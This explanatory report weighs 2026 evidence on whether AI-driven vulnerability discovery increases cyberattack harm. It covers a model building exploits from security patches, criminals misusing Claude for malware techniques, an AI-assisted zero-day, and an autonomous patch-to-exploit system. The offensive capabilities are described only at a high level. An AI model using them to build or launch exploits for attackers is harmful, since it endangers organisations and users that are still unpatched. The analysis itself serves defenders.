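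These numbers are strong evidence against the expectation that every AI discovery would become an attack. They are weaker evidence about attackers who search for flaws themselves, because researchers credit AI when they report a flaw to the vendor, whereas a criminal who finds one with AI has no reason to tell anyone how. Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, through a programme described in *Claude Project Glasswing*, so most attackers did not have the model behind the April announcement. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

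### Why shares can't measure added harm

Even if zero-days remain rare, they could do a lot of damage, as the one in MOVEit did. But the CSA briefing, by Stryker's account, attributes most of the worst incidents of recent years to credential abuse, social engineering or compromised suppliers. This is a better kind of evidence than a count of breaches because it concerns damage, but it too comes from years when zero-days were more expensive.

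A hypothetical example shows why the zero-day share of intrusions is a poor guide to how much AI discovery would add. In a year with 1,000 intrusions, 50 use zero-days. Zero-days then become cheaper. In one version, zero-day intrusions quadruple to 200 and the number of ordinary intrusions stays the same. In the other, zero-day intrusions also rise to 200, but only because the attackers behind 150 ordinary intrusions switch to zero-days. The last column assumes that an ordinary intrusion does 1 unit of damage and a zero-day intrusion does 10.

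| | Zero-day intrusions | All intrusions | Zero-day share | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 1,450 |
| New attacks added | 200 | 1,150 | About 17% | 2,950 |
| Attackers switch method | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 2,800 |

The share rises more in the version where intrusions do not increase. An analyst who had only the two percentages would probably pick the wrong year as having more attacks.

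The last column depends entirely on the invented factor of ten. If all intrusions did equal damage, the new attacks would add 15% and the switch would add nothing. With the factor of ten, damage roughly doubles in both versions, even though zero-days make up at most a fifth of intrusions. So harm can increase a lot when the zero-day share is small, and may not increase at all when the share rises. Telling these cases apart requires the number of intrusions and the damage from each, but the DBIR's sample changes, so it can't provide a reliable count.

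### Discoveries become known flaws

Once a vendor has patched a zero-day that AI found and reported, it becomes one more known flaw, and practitioners already consider known flaws the bigger problem. The argument therefore also rests on a mistaken assumption that AI can add only to the supply of zero-days.

The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the update to work out what was wrong. This used to take specialists days or weeks. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model reproduced 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour.

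They then tested the model on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

The tests cover only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits need an attacker who is already on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further work. Still, Hamiel, who doubts much of Anthropic's announcement, calls the ability to write exploits for known flaws "incredibly impactful".

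One reply is that few of the extra patches will be urgent. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, expects about 66,000 CVEs in 2026, but only around 7% of the year's disclosures pass its filter, which requires a flaw to be in the KEV catalog or have a high predicted chance of exploitation. The number that organisations need to patch urgently has stayed nearly flat. Atkinson, who cites these figures, accepts most of this but says that the ability to pick out the 7% then becomes the scarce resource. The catalog and the predictions are also both based on past attacks, so the filter could miss flaws that attackers used to ignore because exploiting them took too much work.

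Defenders can use the same tools. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard way to find bugs before release, though security researchers once feared they would mostly help attackers. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

How long that lasts depends largely on how quickly flaws are fixed. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, automated systems found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and produced patches for 11. Verizon found that companies with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to fix half of the code flaws in the most common categories. By mid-2026, Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVEs, according to Infosecurity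 Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Most of the patches that might result from those findings had not yet reached anyone.

Once a patch exists, somebody still has to test and install it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that defenders gain if AI can write and test patches quickly and reliably, and that otherwise attackers still have time to exploit the flaws. Mozilla has already moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and the browser downloads them automatically. Industrial controllers and medical devices often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window, and until then anyone can study the patch to find the flaw these devices still have.

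## What does the evidence of 2026 show about attackers and AI?

The breach records in the 2026 DBIR end in October 2025, but the report also includes a study of attackers' AI use that runs to February 2026. Verizon wanted to know whether AI was giving attackers new abilities or helping them with things they could already do. Anthropic supplied data on 793 actors it had sanctioned since March 2025 for malicious use of its Claude models, such as developing malware.

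### What attackers asked an AI to do

Anthropic matched each actor's activity to ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. It counted a technique if the actor had Claude write code for it or carry it out directly. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the actors as high or critical risk, based on signals such as their technical sophistication and how often they had triggered its detection systems.

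Verizon used MITRE's list of known malware and hacking tools to count how many use each technique that attackers sought AI help with. It assumed that techniques used by fewer tools are rarer in real attacks. Across 9,897 observations, the median technique already had 55 known tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Attackers often wanted help with basic jobs such as disguising files or removing traces. One of the rare exceptions was tampering with the firmware that runs before an operating system starts.

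Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. This fits the practitioners' view, but it is weak evidence about zero-days. ATT&CK uses the same technique for exploiting an internet-facing application whether the flaw is ten years old or unknown to anyone but the attacker. An actor who used Claude to find a zero-day in a VPN appliance would therefore look much like one who used it to attack an old, unpatched server. Verizon also points out that the measure can identify uncommon techniques in the catalogue but not wholly new ones, which have no entry.

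The sample is also limited to people whom one company caught misusing its models. More careful attackers may have avoided detection or run an open model on their own computers. The data show what actors sought help with, not whether they broke into anything. The data also end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

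In Verizon's separate analysis of 837 observations of AI-assisted ways into an organisation, phishing made up 44% and exploitation of vulnerabilities 32%. Among recorded breaches, though, phishing was the first way in for 16% in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better messages without making them much more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but if the total number of breaches grew, the number that began with phishing would have grown too, even with a constant share.

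Exploitation rose from 20% to 31% in the breach records, which is why Verizon calls the 32% concerning. But the study doesn't connect any of the 793 actors to a breach. The 32% could include people looking for new flaws as well as people who asked Claude to rewrite an existing exploit in another programming language.

### More exploited flaws, but no flood of zero-days

The September study by Google Threat Intelligence Group covers January 2025 to August 2026, so it includes the first months after the Mythos announcement. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), of the news site The Record, reported that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, which already exceeded the total of about 66,000 that FIRST had expected for the whole year.

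AI is only part of the reason for the rise in reported vulnerabilities. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, the CVE programme now allows more organisations to issue CVE numbers, which raises the count by itself. Google also found that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors.

Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages in the first two rows below, and the third row is the difference between them.

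| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws | 2.5 | 7 |

Google says the increase comes from attackers rapidly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The averages support this, since known flaws account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws a month. Zero-days still make up most of Google's total, partly because the study leaves out flaws from earlier years that attackers first exploited in 2026.

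August may be a warning sign, though one month could easily be a fluke. Google counted 22 zero-days that month, the latest in the study, up from an average of nine or ten a month over the first seven months of the year. That earlier average was barely above the 2025 level.

The practitioners were mostly right about zero-days. Known flaws drove most of the growth, and patching them remained the obvious priority. The wider claim that AI changes little is weaker, because attackers can also use AI to exploit known flaws faster. Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions, patches and published exploit code than to have it search for new zero-days.

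Google describes this only as possible, and its totals don't show which attackers used AI. A simpler explanation is that attackers had far more new flaws to choose from in 2026, which could account for the whole increase even if they were no better at exploiting flaws than before. They exploited about 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of the year. The 127 flaws exploited in 2025 equal about 0.26% of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published that year.

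AI would still matter under that explanation, to the extent that it caused the extra disclosures. For example, an AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency-mining programs. An organisation that took the DBIR's median of 43 days to patch would have remained exposed for more than five weeks after the first attacks.

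The exploited flaws were also more serious. In the first eight months of 2026, attackers exploited 75 flaws that Google rates as high-risk, up from 28 in all of 2025, according to Markovic. Google gives this rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, often on a wide scale, and that directly affect the victim's security. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only 3% of all disclosures.

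### How dangerous are the flaws that AI finds?

In Google's study, 50% of the flaws that AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the AI-discovered flaws as low-risk and 58% as medium-risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings, so the AI-discovered flaws were more often medium-risk but no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

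Google thinks the difference largely reflects which targets researchers choose for their AI agents. Researchers tend to use the agents on critical infrastructure and on the parts of a system that control privileges, where a flaw is more likely to be serious. Researchers working without AI might get similar results on the same targets. The comparison is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

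VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. It combined data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with Garrity's tally of flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs from Project Glasswing.

Garrity compared the 1.3% with a base rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities. The two percentages measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that AI-discovered flaws are ordinary. VulnCheck calculated the base rate by dividing the 495 flaws it had newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in those six months, but many of the 495 were published before then. According to the age breakdown in VulnCheck's full report, evidence of exploitation came more than a month after publication for 304 of them, and more than four years after for 55.

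If the base rate included only flaws that were both published and exploited in those six months, it would be roughly 0.5% to 1%. Attackers may therefore have used AI-discovered flaws somewhat more often than others. It is hard to be sure, because 14 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and some of the AI-discovered flaws may have been public for longer than six months.

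We can't learn much from either version about flaws that attackers find and keep secret, since criminals don't disclose that they used AI to find them. Suppose a criminal group finds ten flaws with AI and uses five. If defenders catch those attacks, the five flaws will get CVEs and join VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, probably with no mention of AI. That will raise the base rate for all flaws but not the rate for AI-discovered ones. Even if attackers were finding many flaws with AI, this comparison would still make AI-discovered flaws look no more dangerous than the rest.

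VulnCheck and Google also differ on how much exploitation grew. VulnCheck's half-yearly count rose by 10%, while Google's monthly average rose by about 70%. VulnCheck's data stop in June, so they miss the summer, and its list is much broader than Google's. A third of its newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plug-ins. A sharp rise in attacks on the more serious flaws could be hard to see in such a broad list.

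Garrity concluded that AI was, for now, more likely to help defenders, and that its impact had been "real but modest". That was a fair reading of the evidence in July. Garrity cautioned that proof of exploitation often arrives late and that the strongest models were not yet widely available.

### A zero-day exploit built with AI

There was already one contrary case in May, when Google reported that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the attacker as a criminal group that planned to use the exploit on a large scale. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computers and could bypass the tool's two-factor authentication. Google told the vendor, which has since released a patch.

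Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The public evidence supports the second claim better than the first. The code included a severity score that the AI had apparently made up, and it was formatted like a textbook example. These are signs that AI wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. A more careful group could have removed these signs, so similar cases may have gone unnoticed.

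It is unclear how much damage the exploit would have done. Mistakes by the criminals probably interfered with its use, and Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the planned attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in a comment reported by Greenberg that the AI vulnerability race has "already begun". One flawed attempt supports that claim but not a much broader one. It also shows that criminals were trying to use AI for zero-days as well as old flaws, and that they planned mass exploitation, where a zero-day would be most worth its cost.

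### The attacks of autumn 2026

By autumn, there was more evidence of attackers using AI during intrusions, not just to prepare them, though only a minority did so. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*, released in October, found that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology was advancing, and that they were exploiting high-severity flaws in an average of three days. That left defenders very little time to patch, whether or not the attacker used AI.

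A month later, Google's post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted the company's AI security products. The main evidence came from a server that attackers had left exposed. The server ran a system that compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation without a human involved.

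The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operation had gone beyond laboratory testing. A comment in Russian described the system as a pilot, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's findings are compatible with Rapid7's, because Google was reporting a single first case, while Rapid7 was describing most of the attacks it tracked.

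The system worked from patches, so it was attacking known flaws. Google wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still using stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but that the speed and scale were new. Google's account matches almost exactly what practitioners had argued about methods, but it undermines the conclusion that AI adds little, because automating the step from patch to exploit leaves organisations less time to install the patch.

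Several groups were also using open-source AI tools designed to test a company's defences with its permission. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google found both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with such tools. For now, the tools leave many traces that help defenders detect them, though Google expects them to become stealthier. Because clumsier attacks are easier to detect, they may be overrepresented in the cases investigators see.

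Defenders also face what Markovic describes as a flood of AI-written exploits that don't work. Someone may have to test each one to find that out, which takes time away from patching the flaws attackers are using.
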